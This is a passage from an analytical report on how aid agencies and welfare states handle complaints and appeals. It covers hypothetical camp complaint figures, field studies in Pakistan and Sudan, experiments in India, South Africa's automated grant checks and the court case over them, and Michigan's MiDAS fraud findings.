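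When people are too exhausted to complain, their silence can look like indifference. Kahn describes Venezuelans who left their country on foot, many of them walking up to 16 hours a day and expecting to do so for about 13 days. They stopped at aid posts to eat, drink and perhaps rest. A roadside agency would get few complaints from them, even if its food was very bad.

### Several barriers at once

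Adding complaint channels helps less when the same people face several barriers. Suppose that among 100 adults, 40 have no phone and 50 cannot write. If the two problems were unrelated, a hotline and a complaint box together would leave out about 20 people. If everyone without a phone also cannot write, the two channels leave out 40, and the box reaches nobody the hotline misses. Many places are probably closer to the second case, since poverty makes it harder both to stay in school and to buy a phone.

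Fear and low expectations make things worse because they can deter a person from using any channel. An undocumented woman who speaks a minority language might overcome the language barrier if the agency hires an operator who speaks it. She would still have to believe that the operator will not pass her details to the police, and that the call is worth making. Rohingya refugees have faced decades of marginalisation, and Lough and colleagues argue that asking them how well an agency consulted them on water and sanitation is almost meaningless while their language and rights are under attack.

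Agencies tend to deal with exclusion one trait at a time, such as age or disability. Lough and colleagues give the example of agencies that recruit more women or people with disabilities to camp committees without changing what stops them from speaking there. Felstiner and colleagues saw a similar risk in reforms that made courts cheaper to use. If inequality already determines who recognises an injury and blames someone for it, cheaper courts mostly help the people who do both. A better hotline could widen inequality in the same way, unless the agency also changes what people know and expect.

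### Why a quiet camp can have more errors

Two hypothetical camps, each with 10,000 households, illustrate how barriers to complaining affect complaint figures. In the northern camp, operators speak the main languages and the agency has corrected mistakes before. In the southern camp, people must complain to a committee they fear, and few of them know the selection criteria.

| | Northern camp | Southern camp |
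|---|---|---|
| Wrongly excluded households | 200 | 1,000 |
| Recognise the loss (naming) | 160 (80%) | 500 (50%) |
| Blame the agency and think it could put things right (blaming) | 120 (75%) | 200 (40%) |
| Complain to the agency (claiming) | 60 (50%) | 20 (10%) |

Percentages are shares of the row above. The southern camp has five times as many errors and a third as many complaints. The reason is that:

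complaints about errors = number of errors × share of errors that lead to a complaint

In the northern camp, 30 percent of errors lead to a complaint, compared with 2 percent in the southern camp. The north therefore produces 60 complaints and the south 20, even though the south has five times as many errors. Someone who sees only the complaint totals would send help to the wrong camp.

Comparing a camp with its own past can mislead too. Suppose the southern agency replaces the committee with a private, toll-free line, and the last percentage in its column rises from 10 to 50. Complaints rise from 20 to 100, even though the agency makes no more errors than before. If head office judges managers by complaint numbers, it will give this manager a worse rating for improving the way people complain.

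Both problems probably occur in real data. From October 2024 to March 2025, CHS Alliance received no reports of sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment from Sudan, Haiti or Mali, although many of its reporting organisations work there. The three countries ranked 6th, 12th and 10th on an index of risk compiled for UN and other aid agencies, so some incidents probably went unreported.

The scheme's worldwide total then fell from 204 incidents in that period to 145 a year later, after funding cuts. Mathilde Belli, who coordinates the scheme, told Baldwin that the drop was a "red flag", because agencies had lost trusted staff and in some cases whole reporting channels. The lower total is not evidence that aid has become safer. The comparison is also rough, because the earlier total included some cases with unknown dates and the scheme's membership changes.

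A rise in complaints can be just as hard to interpret. In its most sensitive category, the aid group Acted received 91 alerts about its own work in 2021 and 277 in 2024, according to its *Accountability towards communities* (2025). Between those years, it introduced a central online system for registering complaints and expanded the team that handles sensitive ones. Misconduct may have increased, or Acted may have learned about more of it.

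A high number of complaints may also include few appeals. Acted counted 105,443 complaints about its work in 2024, 31,726 of them from Africa. In one category of the African complaints, 98 percent were requests for assistance. As with the "Food Ration" tickets in Doolow, readers cannot tell from the label how many of these requests were appeals.

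## Do complaints change what aid agencies decide?

When an appeal reaches staff who can act on it, an agency can change one decision, the way it runs the programme, or the targeting rule, which determines who qualifies. Suppose a widow is missing from a list for shelter grants because the register still shows her late husband as an earner. If staff correct the entry and pay her the grant, they reverse an individual decision. If they start paying the grant in smaller instalments because builders keep asking them to, they adjust the programme, but the widow still gets no grant. If they stop treating a registered earner as proof of income, they change the targeting rule, and widows who never complained may benefit too.

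Most of the evidence that complaints change decisions concerns adjustments to programmes. Agencies also reverse individual decisions, but they rarely publish how many, and examples of complaints that changed a targeting rule are scarce. In *Improving beneficiary feedback mechanisms for refugees*, a rapid review for the British government, Price (2018) found that feedback mostly affected activities or programmes and seldom strategic decisions. Price also warned that the evidence was weak and that it was difficult to tell whether feedback had caused a change.

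The review describes pilots that the charity World Vision and its partners ran in seven maternal and child health projects between 2014 and 2016. Project staff handled most complaints themselves and replied directly to the people who made them. They passed little of the feedback to higher levels, and it played no part in how the projects accounted to their donor. A complaint handled only within the project can change a clinic's opening hours, but it is unlikely to change a rule that head office and a donor have agreed.

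### What changed in Sudan, Pakistan and Haiti

The most detailed field studies come from ALNAP and CDA Collaborative Learning Projects, a non-profit that studies how aid works in practice. *Humanitarian feedback mechanisms* (Bonino, Jean and Knox Clarke, 2014) compared three programmes: World Vision's food aid in camps in Darfur, IOM's shelter programme after floods in Pakistan, and a Red Cross programme that helped people leave the camps in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. Researchers visited between November 2012 and May 2013, interviewed staff and recipients, and tried to trace what happened to the feedback.

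In Pakistan, IOM gave each household 26,000 rupees to build a one-room shelter, at first in instalments of 6,000, 10,000 and 10,000. Villagers said that 6,000 rupees did not pay for a strong foundation. Many had nothing left for lime, and lime bought with the second instalment did not have enough time to slake (react with water) before they needed it. After the first 5,000 households had enrolled, IOM switched to instalments of 8,000, 8,000 and 10,000. The total and the list of recipients stayed the same.

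None of the changes that Bonino and colleagues list for the three host agencies altered who qualified for aid. In Darfur, feedback helped World Vision argue for vouchers that paid for milling grain. In Haiti, the Red Cross redesigned its temporary shelters to include a veranda and more than one door.

They distinguish feedback about day-to-day delivery, which a project can often act on, from feedback about the "big picture", which may challenge the whole premise of a programme or need several organisations to respond. A complaint about a targeting rule is usually big-picture feedback. An appeal from one household fits neither category well, because it asks for something small that the person who hears it often cannot grant. In the three countries, field staff could explain a decision but generally had no power over selection or eligibility, so they passed the matter to colleagues for checking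 or to a manager.

Managers did not rely on feedback alone either. Every significant programme change the researchers found was also supported by other evidence, such as household surveys, market data or field visits. This caution is reasonable for a targeting rule, because rewriting the rule to suit the people who complain could make things worse for a group that complains less. But it makes little sense for an individual appeal, such as the widow bringing her husband's death certificate, where a market survey would add nothing.

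IOM came closest to having an appeal procedure. When someone told its call centre that they had been left off a list unfairly, staff had to visit within 72 hours. For complaints about eligibility, head office asked field staff for an investigation report, photographs and a written statement from the complainant that the issue was resolved. The call centre took about 1,400 calls a year, but we cannot tell from that number how many visits led to a household being added to the list.

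All three agencies had volunteered and wanted to learn from the research, so ordinary practice was probably worse. The study also set a modest standard, counting a mechanism as effective if staff collected, acknowledged and documented feedback and gave some form of response. A prompt, polite refusal would meet that standard even if it was wrong.

### Why feedback loses out when staff decide

Staff who decide on a programme have budgets, procurement records, output figures and expert opinions in front of them. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Feedback to Action*, feedback gets "crowded out" because staff prioritise the data that donors and head office require them to report, and because they are unsure what to make of feedback, which can be partial or contradictory and takes time to interpret.

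The charity tested a remedy in Uganda with CDA and a political scientist. They invited 90 organisations that worked with refugees and displaced people, and 51 took part, represented by 57 staff. Eighty-nine percent gathered feedback formally, but only 23 percent of participants were confident that their organisation used it effectively. About half the time, organisations were unable to make the changes people asked for. Eighty percent named a lack of resources as a key obstacle, and 57 percent named donor restrictions.

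At a one-day workshop in April 2017, the researchers gave participants a 12-page worksheet and asked them to write down some feedback they had received, the actions they could take and the obstacles they expected. Participants then planned a way around each obstacle and committed to a date. The worksheet was based on psychological research suggesting that people are more likely to reach a goal if they decide in advance how to handle obstacles.

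About four months later, the share of staff who reported discussing feedback in five or more recent meetings had risen from 15 to 24 percent, and the share who reported using it to make small changes had risen from 69 to 77 percent. Neither rise was statistically significant. Only 43 people answered the follow-up survey, so eight percentage points represent three or four people. The study had no control group, and participants were describing their own behaviour to the people who had trained them. The researchers were confident that a larger study would find significant effects, but these results don't show whether it would.

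The worksheet made no difference to large changes in programme design. The researchers had expected this, because such changes usually need money and a donor's approval. A better summary will help staff who ignore complaints because they have too much to read, but it will only show the problem more clearly to staff who lack the money or authority to act. For decisions about who gets aid, the Ugandan results point more towards a lack of money or authority. CDA also spent several days with each of six agencies and found that the most common kind of feedback was outside the agency's mandate, and that staff felt helpless when they received it.

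Some organisations may also not want others to see the complaints they receive. *An Assessment of AAP Coordination in Afghanistan* (Rogers and Waizy, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which found that organisations were reluctant to share data for fear of criticism. This matters for targeting because several agencies may use the same list or criteria. If ten agencies each receive five similar complaints and don't share them, each may conclude that the mistakes are isolated.

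### How aid organisations score on complaints

The Core Humanitarian Standard (CHS) lets organisations compare their performance with a common set of commitments. CHS Alliance's *CHS Verification Framework* (2024) covers nine, the fifth of which concerns complaints. An organisation can assess itself, or outside auditors can verify or certify it. A score of 0 means a serious failing, and 3 means the organisation meets the requirement.

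Complaints have repeatedly received the lowest average score in CHS Alliance's accountability reports, with 1.91 in the 2020 edition and 1.94 in the 2022 edition. The *HAR 2020 Executive Summary* (2020) gives a sample of 56 organisations that completed verification in 2018 and 2019. The *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2022 Executive Summary* (2022) gives a sample of 95 organisations, with scores covering 2015 to 2021. Because the two periods overlap and the organisations differ, the rise of 0.03 does not show progress.

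CHS Alliance (2024) found that complaints scored lowest and coordination highest under self-assessment, independent verification and certification, so harsh self-assessment alone does not explain the low scores for complaints. The weakness persisted as more organisations joined. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Core Humanitarian Standard CHS verification insights* still lists safe complaint mechanisms as a challenge in a global dashboard of 163 organisations. The total has since reached 194, including 45 national NGOs, according to CHS Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

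The 1.94 average therefore predates the recent funding cuts. It also measures how well organisations handle complaints, including complaints about abuse, rather than how often complaints change a decision. An organisation could raise its score by training its investigators and protecting confidentiality better, without changing its distribution lists.

CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* draws on data from more than 200 verified organisations, wider studies, and contributions from people who have lived through crises. It concludes that standards, mechanisms and reporting requirements have multiplied without consistently changing behaviour. Organisations that ignore their commitments often face no consequences. When money runs short, community engagement and safeguarding are among the first functions that organisations cut.

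Coordination has shrunk too. In Afghanistan, the national working group on accountability merged with the one on disability in 2026, and Rogers and Waizy mention a similar merger in north-east Nigeria. This may not be entirely a loss, since Afghan working groups had run overlapping surveys and training courses when money was plentiful, and the assessment suggests that tighter budgets could lead them to work together.

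One encouraging finding in the 2026 report is that organisations that keep measuring themselves against the standard become more accountable, and they improve most in the hardest areas. Measurement may be part of the reason, since managers can use a low score to argue for more staff and money. But organisations that return for another check are probably keener to improve than those that drop out, and those that start with very low scores have more room to rise. The largest humanitarian organisations have not gone through verification, so the data leave out some of those with the most aid to allocate.

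### Experiments outside emergencies

None of these studies can show what would have happened without the complaints. To find out, researchers have turned to government programmes in India, where they could make randomised comparisons between places. This research is fairly recent. Robinson (2013), in *Complaining to the State*, noted that there were few studies of how Indian welfare programmes handle grievances.

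One large experiment took place in Telangana, the state whose software confused Bismillah Bee's husband with a car owner. In May 2018 the government began paying registered landowners 4,000 rupees an acre before the planting season, and local agricultural officers had to get cheques to 5.7 million farmers. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues worked with the government to randomly select about a quarter of the state's 498 officers (*Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, 2021). The state agriculture commissioner told these officers that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers, ask whether and when their cheques had arrived, and send the results to the officers and their superiors.

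The researchers measured the effect with bank records for every farmer. In areas without the calls, 83 percent of farmers received their money. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected the calls, so 7.8 percent fewer farmers missed out and about 17,800 more received their money. The share who received it before the monsoon also rose by 2.4 points, from 69 percent. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered.

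Farmers with the least land gained about twice as much as the average farmer. Only around 60 percent of farmers had a phone number on file, but the study found no evidence that officers favoured those who did. By the time the call centre's reports came out, farmers already had nearly 95 percent of the cheques they would ever receive. Officers must therefore have worked harder because they expected their superiors to see the results.

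The calls worked without any farmer having to complain. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast them with India's subsidised food system, which serves hundreds of millions of people and loses about a third of its supplies along the way. The authorities registered only 8,292 complaints about that system between 2012 and 2016. But the calls could only improve delivery to people the state had already decided to pay, which excluded tenant farmers with no registered land.

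### A complaint with a hearing

The state of Bihar offers a closer test of complaints. Its chief minister and other ministers used to hear grievances in person at public sessions. According to the Government of Bihar's *Lokshikayat*, people kept coming back, and a small minority said their problem was unsolved although the records listed it as "Disposed".

A Bihar law that took effect in June 2016 gave people a right to a hearing and to learn the decision within 60 working days (Government of Bihar, *About Acts*). The complainant, the responsible official and a grievance officer attend the hearing. The Statesman reports that grievance officers can summon the agencies involved and issue an order with reasons. Video Volunteers judged Bihar's grievance platform the most promising in its 2017 study of India's platforms (*Where Do Grievances Go*, 2025).

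The state now counts closing a case separately from solving the problem. The government's own figures in *BRPGRA Best Practice* (2018) show that officers closed 99.2 percent of cases and redressed about 80 percent at the first stage. Including people who won a first appeal raises the share redressed to 91 percent. Few aid agencies publish separate figures for closed and redressed cases.

In *Something to Complain About*, Sharan and Kumar (2020) tested whether complaints made a difference. The complainants were local politicians, each representing a ward of about 225 households. They were supposed to build drains, lanes and water connections with state money, which reached them through the head of the village council. In the first year, representatives from the Scheduled Castes, who face the most severe caste discrimination, completed 29 percent fewer projects if the village head came from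 another caste group. Sharan and Kumar isolated this effect by comparing councils just above and below the population threshold at which the state reserves the head's post for someone from a Scheduled Caste.

The team phoned a random selection of the 1,629 Scheduled Caste representatives in the experiment, explained the law and offered to file a complaint about the stalled work. The offer raised the share who complained by 41 percentage points. Three to four months later, the share of wards where a project had started was about 6 percentage points higher than in the comparison group, an increase of 24 percent.

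These figures also give a rough idea of what one complaint achieves. If the offer worked only by producing complaints, then:

extra projects per extra complaint = 6.4 ÷ 41 ≈ 0.16

100 extra complaints led to about 16 projects that would not otherwise have started by the time of the survey. This is far below the official 80 percent, but that rate covers complaints of every kind and includes problems that would have been solved anyway. Some of the projects in the experiment may also have started after the survey. An agency that counts its resolved cases without a comparison group will probably overestimate what its complaint system achieves.

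Telling people about the system did much less than helping them use it. In a smaller experiment with 271 representatives, information alone raised complaints by 7 points. Travelling to file a complaint cost about three-quarters of a day's minimum wage, and complainants had to make further trips for the hearings. Only a quarter of these elected politicians had heard of the system and could answer basic questions about it, so a widow in a camp would probably need at least as much help.

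The effects spread beyond the people who complained. VoxDev's *Something to complain about* (2020) reports that projects became 8 percentage points more likely to start in neighbouring wards, although complaints there rose by only 2.5 points. Sharan and Kumar suggest that village heads who saw one complaint released money elsewhere to avoid another.

### What the working cases share

Bihar's system combines a deadline, a hearing and an officer with authority over the official named in the complaint. The experiment tested these together, so it cannot show which matters most. Bihar's history suggests that a hearing alone is not enough, even when the chief minister hears the complaint. A deadline alone is also weak, since staff can meet it by closing a complaint without resolving it. IOM's procedure in Pakistan guarded against this by asking complainants to confirm in writing that the issue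 was resolved, although someone who depends on the agency may find it hard to refuse.

Authority over the responsible official seems more important. Telangana's farmers had no hearing, but the officers who handed out the cheques knew that their superiors would see the results. The site managers in Somalia could only refer tickets to other organisations, which resolved very few of them, partly for lack of money. The comparison is therefore only suggestive.

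In both Indian programmes, the state had also fixed the rules and set the money aside in advance, so a complainant or caller only had to show that an official had not delivered something the state already owed. Many appeals in aid are harder because the household and the agency may disagree about whether the household is poor enough, and a successful appeal may take a place from someone else. A hearing and a deadline would probably change fewer of those decisions. They should work best where the rule is clear and the record is wrong, as when a widow's husband is still listed as an earner.

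### The case for feedback that leaves the list alone

A feedback system can be worth having even if it never changes who gets aid. If IOM had not listened to villagers in Pakistan, many more families might have built on weak foundations. In Haiti, call centre staff answered 60 to 70 percent of questions without passing them on, so people did not have to wait for a reply about a payment date or a meeting. Participants in World Vision's pilots valued being asked for their views, whatever the outcome.

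Agencies also learn of some cases of sexual exploitation and abuse through complaint channels. An agency that closed its hotline because complaints rarely changed a distribution list would lose those reports too.

Tight budgets partly excuse agencies that reject most appeals. Many people who complain about being left out need help that the programme cannot afford, as in the Malawian camp with too few funded places, so a low rate of reversals does not prove that the agency ignores its mistakes. Agencies should still correct wrong entries in the register, whatever their budget.

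The reversal rate alone cannot distinguish a careful agency from a careless one. Suppose two agencies each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 50 decisions. If 60 of the appealed decisions were wrong at the first agency and 400 at the second, the first corrected 83 percent of its appealed errors and the second 12.5 percent. Both would report upholding 5 percent of appeals. To tell them apart, someone outside the agencies would have to re-examine a sample of the appeals each one rejected.

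## What happened to appeals when eligibility checks were automated?

People in South Africa lodge about a million appeals a month over the Social Relief of Distress grant, and nearly all the appeals fail. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to poor adults aged 18 to 59. The government created it in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* that, until then, able-bodied adults of that age had no social assistance apart from an unemployment insurance fund that few could draw on.

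In 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court over the grant's rules. The case has put a lot of detail on the public record about how an automated system treats people who dispute its results. Much of the evidence comes from the parties to the case. Howson and colleagues, for example, work for the institute.

### How the checks work

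Since April 2022 people have been able to apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) then looks for them in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. An entry that suggests a job or other support can lead to a refusal. SASSA also checks every month how much money has come into the applicant's bank account, and refuses that month's grant if the total is above R624. The regulations call all this a "proxy means test", but it looks for signs of income or other support rather than estimating poverty from household traits, as the formulas described earlier do.

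The bank check detects deposits but not what they are for. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* (2023), SASSA treated child maintenance, money held for relatives and one-off help from friends as income. Checking month by month also penalises people with irregular earnings. A woman who earns R900 in March and nothing in April or May averages R300 a month, well under the limit, but she loses the grant for March.

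Some people never apply, so SASSA never checks their eligibility and they have no decision to appeal. The Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJ SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026) describes a survey in which a quarter of people who had never received the grant in its current form had not applied. On average, 70 percent of these non-applicants were eligible in a given month. About 23 percent did not think they qualified, 15 percent had no device to apply on, and 12 percent thought they qualified but expected a refusal.

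### Did 10 million people lose the grant?

Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) puts the number of beneficiaries at 16 million when the grant began and 5.6 million by 2022. The 16 million figure, which also appears in the High Court's judgment, is almost certainly wrong. Howson and colleagues give only 3.1 million recipients by the end of 2020. According to SERI, the legal organisation representing the two groups, close to 16 million people applied in March 2022, when applications peaked, so the figure probably counts applicants rather than recipients.

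A sounder comparison, which neither side disputes, comes from the High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Between March and April 2022, applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. New regulations had just cut the income limit from R595 to R350.

Approvals halved because applications halved, while SASSA approved 69 percent of applications in both months. People may have stayed away because of the lower limit, the online form or the need to apply again under the new rules. BusinessTech's *South Africa's big social grant dilemma* instead attributes the fall in approvals to the bank check, which began in the same month.

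The checks seem to have mattered more later. By March 2023 the limit had risen to R624 after another lawsuit, and 14 million people applied. SASSA approved 8.3 million, or 59 percent. A higher limit should have raised the approval rate if the applicants were otherwise similar, but they may not have been.

### An appeal without new evidence

Applicants whom SASSA refuses have 90 days to appeal, also online. They choose a reason from a list and wait up to three months for a text message. An independent tribunal with members from outside SASSA and the Department of Social Development decides the appeals, according to The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals*.

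The regulations barred appellants from submitting anything they had not given SASSA when they applied, and the application form had no place for extra documents. Suppose a man's brother sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother, and SASSA refuses him the grant because the deposit is more than R624. He can't show the tribunal his pharmacy receipt, so its members have only the deposit record that the software used. The Institute for Economic Justice therefore argued, in *IEJ and #PTG file replying affidavit in SRD grant court case*, that the appeal simply repeats the flawed check.

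In *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the department's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, gives the state's view of the appeal, in which applicants learn why they failed, correct the relevant database, and have the tribunal check the databases again. This could help someone whose old job still appears in the unemployment insurance records, but that person first has to persuade a second government office to correct its files. Judge Leonard Twala called it absurd to put that duty on applicants, since the databases belong to the government. Correcting a database also would not help the man with the receipt, because his bank record is already accurate.

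Mtshali, a 58-year-old whose application was refused, told the news site Context that dealing with the system was "like shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo".

### What the 33 and 99 percent measure

The institute's lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the appeal court that database errors may wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants, and that the state refuses 99 percent of appeals.

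The 33 percent is best read as a share of eligible applicants, which is how the institute put it in 2023, not as the share of database entries that are wrong. The judgment quotes a similar estimate from October 2021 by SALDRU, a South African research unit, that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, or 35 percent. The researchers did not audit individual files. They inferred the figure from the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years old, and from how often South Africans move in and out of work. The estimate predates the bank check of April 2022, so it can't describe all the errors in the present system.

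The 99 percent is a share of appeals, and several counts roughly agree with it.

| Appeals counted | Number | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appeals, July to October 2022 | Over 1.2 million a month | 0.5–0.83% | Institute for Economic Justice |
| Appeals about income, same months | 1.2–1.5 million a month | 0% | Institute for Economic Justice |
| One financial year, department's figures | About 10 million | About 1.1% | The Citizen |
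| Brickhill's figure in August 2026 | About 1 million a month | 1% | Roberts |

The department put the success rate of appeals at "around 2%", but it said it had approved roughly 112,000, which is 1.1 percent of 10 million appeals. Because SASSA makes a new decision on the grant each month, one person can appeal twelve times a year, so 12 million appeals could come from anywhere between one million and 12 million people.

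Together, the two figures do not show how many of the failed appeals should have succeeded, because neither measures how many appellants were eligible. John Mokoele, who directs social assistance appeals at the department, took the low success rate as a sign that its checks were catching people who did not qualify, which would be right if almost every appellant were ineligible.

In the Institute for Economic Justice's survey, Howson and colleagues questioned 900 people who lived below the poverty line and had gone without the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. On average, 76 percent of them met the criteria in a given month. The institute attributes 80 percent of rejections to misclassified financial status and reports that only 5.3 percent of appeals by eligible people succeeded.

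That last figure comes closest to measuring whether the appeal corrects mistakes, but it is probably too low. The survey included only people who had missed at least one payment, so it left out anyone whose appeals had restored every month's grant. Respondents also had some reason to understate their income, and the researchers worked for a party to the lawsuit. Still, the success rate among eligible people would have to be many times higher for the appeal to be a reliable safeguard.

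The lack of successful appeals in the table is harder to explain away. In each of four months, more than a million people appealed against a finding that they had too much money, and none won. If the bank check had been wrong in only one case in 10,000, a tribunal that examined the facts would have reversed at least 120 decisions a month.

Part of the explanation is that the rule is broad. If every deposit counts as income, the man with the pharmacy receipt loses even when the tribunal believes him. But some people say they never received the deposit at all. In GroundUp's *R350 grant*, a woman named Govender insists that no income other than the social grant has reached her account. A bank statement could settle such a dispute in a few minutes.

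### The High Court's ruling

On 23 January 2025, Twala ruled for the two groups on almost every point. He found no good reason to make poor people apply online when people seeking other grants can go to an office. He defined income as money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a one-off gift. He also struck down the regulations on database and bank checks, the R624 limit and the size of the grant. Because 10 to 15 percent of successful applicants went unpaid each month, he gave SASSA four months to produce a plan for paying them.

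Twala deleted the word "not" from the regulation that said appellants "may not" submit new evidence. The state had already conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should become a full rehearing. He doubted that this would be enough, because someone who needs the grant to eat can't wait months for an answer.

He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud. He also let SASSA keep asking applicants how they support themselves, and declined to set a new grant amount.

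His most contentious finding was that the government had used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. He pointed out that it had budgeted for 10.5 million people while accepting that more than 18.3 million had insufficient means. Treasury replied that the checks exist to remove people who do not qualify, and that a lower number of recipients doesn't make them irrational. An appeal that excludes evidence is defective whatever the government's motive.

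### The state's case on appeal

Twala himself gave the government permission to appeal, as GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* reported. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had not ruled three months later. The government has meanwhile extended the grant, which about 8 million people receive, to March 2028.

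Most of the state's argument is about money. In *South Africa*, Damons (2026) reported from the hearing that Treasury put the cost of the changes at R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rise. Roberts gives the top of the range as R109 billion. The grant cost R35.2 billion in March 2025, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that the High Court had intruded on spending decisions that belong to the government.

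Brickhill objected that Treasury had shown the judges the largest possible sums without context. He said the R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1 percent of the social assistance budget.

Correcting mistakes under the existing rules would cost much less than R139 billion. Paying R370 a month to all 4.5 million people who SALDRU estimated were wrongly rejected would cost about R20 billion a year. This figure is rough because SALDRU's estimate is from 2021 and the rules have changed. It is still more than half of what the grant costs now, so a working appeal process could put pressure on the budget. That gives the government a reason to resist one, whatever its officials intend.

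The state also defends counting gifts and loans as income. In its view, the grant is short-term relief, and income means any money a person can use to survive that month. Someone who gets a gift of R1,000 one month and nothing the next would lose the grant only for the first month. This rule is coherent for gifts the applicant can spend, but it makes little sense for money that belongs to someone else. Brickhill argued that the rule also gives people an incentive to go hungry rather than accept help.

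If the judges uphold the ruling, the state wants at least 12 months before it takes effect. The state says the checks would otherwise end immediately, leaving the grant open to fraud.

### What automation does well

Van Eeden told the court that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing it with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He has a point, because spending ten minutes a month on each person would take officials 2.5 million hours a month, the work of more than 15,000 full-time staff. The government also set up the grant very quickly in 2020, as Twala acknowledged, and could hardly have done so with interviews and paper files.

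Software can also reach people whom a local official might expect to pay a bribe or, as in Bihar, might neglect because of their caste. A database check applies the same test in every village. Twala worried about discretion too, and criticised the regulations for letting officials decide what to do when the bank and database checks disagreed.

Applying the same eligibility test to everyone affects some people more than others. An outdated employment record mostly harms people who move in and out of short-term jobs, and the online form shuts out people without phones. Complaints that applicants posted on X show only that the people who complained were online, yet the department cited the institute's reliance on them to argue that digital access is not a barrier. Phone surveys of aid recipients also miss people without phones.

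The government has since put self-help kiosks in some SASSA offices. Brickhill said these were pilots, and that people could not walk into just any office and get help. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) accuses Treasury of pressing SASSA to extend similar checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities.

The arguments for automating the first decision don't require automating the appeal as well. Van Eeden admitted that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said that those people can appeal. The state's defence of fast, imperfect checks therefore relies on appeals to catch their mistakes.

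### Michigan, Jordan and Lebanon

In theory, Michigan's unemployment agency gave people a better appeal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used its MiDAS software to accuse claimants of fraud without any human involvement. The software compared claimants' records with those of their employers. Some mismatches arose only because it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did with annual income. The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. People who did not reply within ten days could face a finding of fraud and a penalty of four times the disputed benefits.

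Claimants could protest within 30 days and eventually have a hearing before an administrative judge, who could listen to them and look at pay slips. Many missed the deadline because they first heard of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund.

Agency staff later re-examined 22,427 of the fully automated findings and judged 93 percent to be wrong. Of about 31,000 other findings in which staff had played some part, 44 percent were wrong. Because the agency reviewed findings whether or not anyone had appealed, these rates are much better evidence about the original decisions than South Africa's appeal statistics. They also suggest that involving a person in the process does not guarantee accuracy.

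Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court allowed people the agency had accused of fraud to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Jordan's Takaful programme posed a different problem because it ranked families against one another. *Automated Neglect* (Human Rights Watch, 2023) described how the National Aid Fund, with World Bank support, used 57 indicators to rank applicants for cash. Owning a car could count against a family, even one that could hardly afford to drive it. Under a ranking, a family can prove that the Fund got a fact wrong, move up the list and still receive nothing, because the cut-off depends on how poor everyone else is.

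In Lebanon, WFP and UNHCR used a proxy means test, based on data UNHCR already held, to choose which Syrian refugee households received cash. Excluded households could ask for a review during an appeal round. Correcting the number of children might change the formula's estimate, but if the formula misjudged a family whose details were correct, the family would need a reviewer with the authority to override the result.

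The number of appeals and reversals in Jordan and Lebanon would show how often reviewers used such authority. Without those counts, the two programmes can be compared with South Africa's only on what an appeal could consider, not on results.

### Re-running the rule or examining the facts

The difference can be written out in three lines:

first decision = rule applied to the record

re-run appeal = same rule applied to the record on the day of the appeal

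factual appeal = rule applied to what the reviewer finds to be true

Re-running an eligibility check can change the result only if someone has changed the record since the first check. It can fix an error caused by a late update, but not one caused by a deposit the software misclassified or an entry another office refuses to correct. In South Africa, the tribunal's independence made little difference because its members could examine only the disputed record.

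A factual appeal needs a reviewer who can accept new evidence and prefer it to the database, and a rule that makes those facts relevant. If Twala had allowed new evidence but kept the rule that every deposit counts as income, the man with the receipt could have proved his story and still lost his appeal.

Appeals succeed far more often where people can explain themselves. In Northern Ireland, 58.2 percent of social security appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in the year to March 2026, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*. These appeals don't concern an automated system, and people who go to a hearing probably have stronger cases and more help. The gap between 58 percent and 1 percent is too large for the hearing alone to explain, but it shows that a very low success rate is not normal for benefit appeals.

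South Africa could not give everyone a hearing at the present volume. A million one-hour hearings a month would need more than 6,000 full-time reviewers, and each hearing could easily cost more than the R370 at stake. If reviewers instead spent ten minutes per case on a bank statement and a short explanation, about 1,000 would be needed.

The number of appeals depends partly on the system's design. SASSA repeats its checks every month, so the same misunderstanding can lead to a new refusal and a new appeal each time. If a reviewer found that a regular deposit was child maintenance, and that finding carried over to later months, the applicant could appeal once instead of twelve times.

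## What must a person be told in order to challenge a decision?

A reviewer willing to look at new evidence can help only people who know which fact to dispute. A refusal notice might contain a score, the data behind it, or advice on how to qualify next time. Computer scientists have mostly studied the advice.

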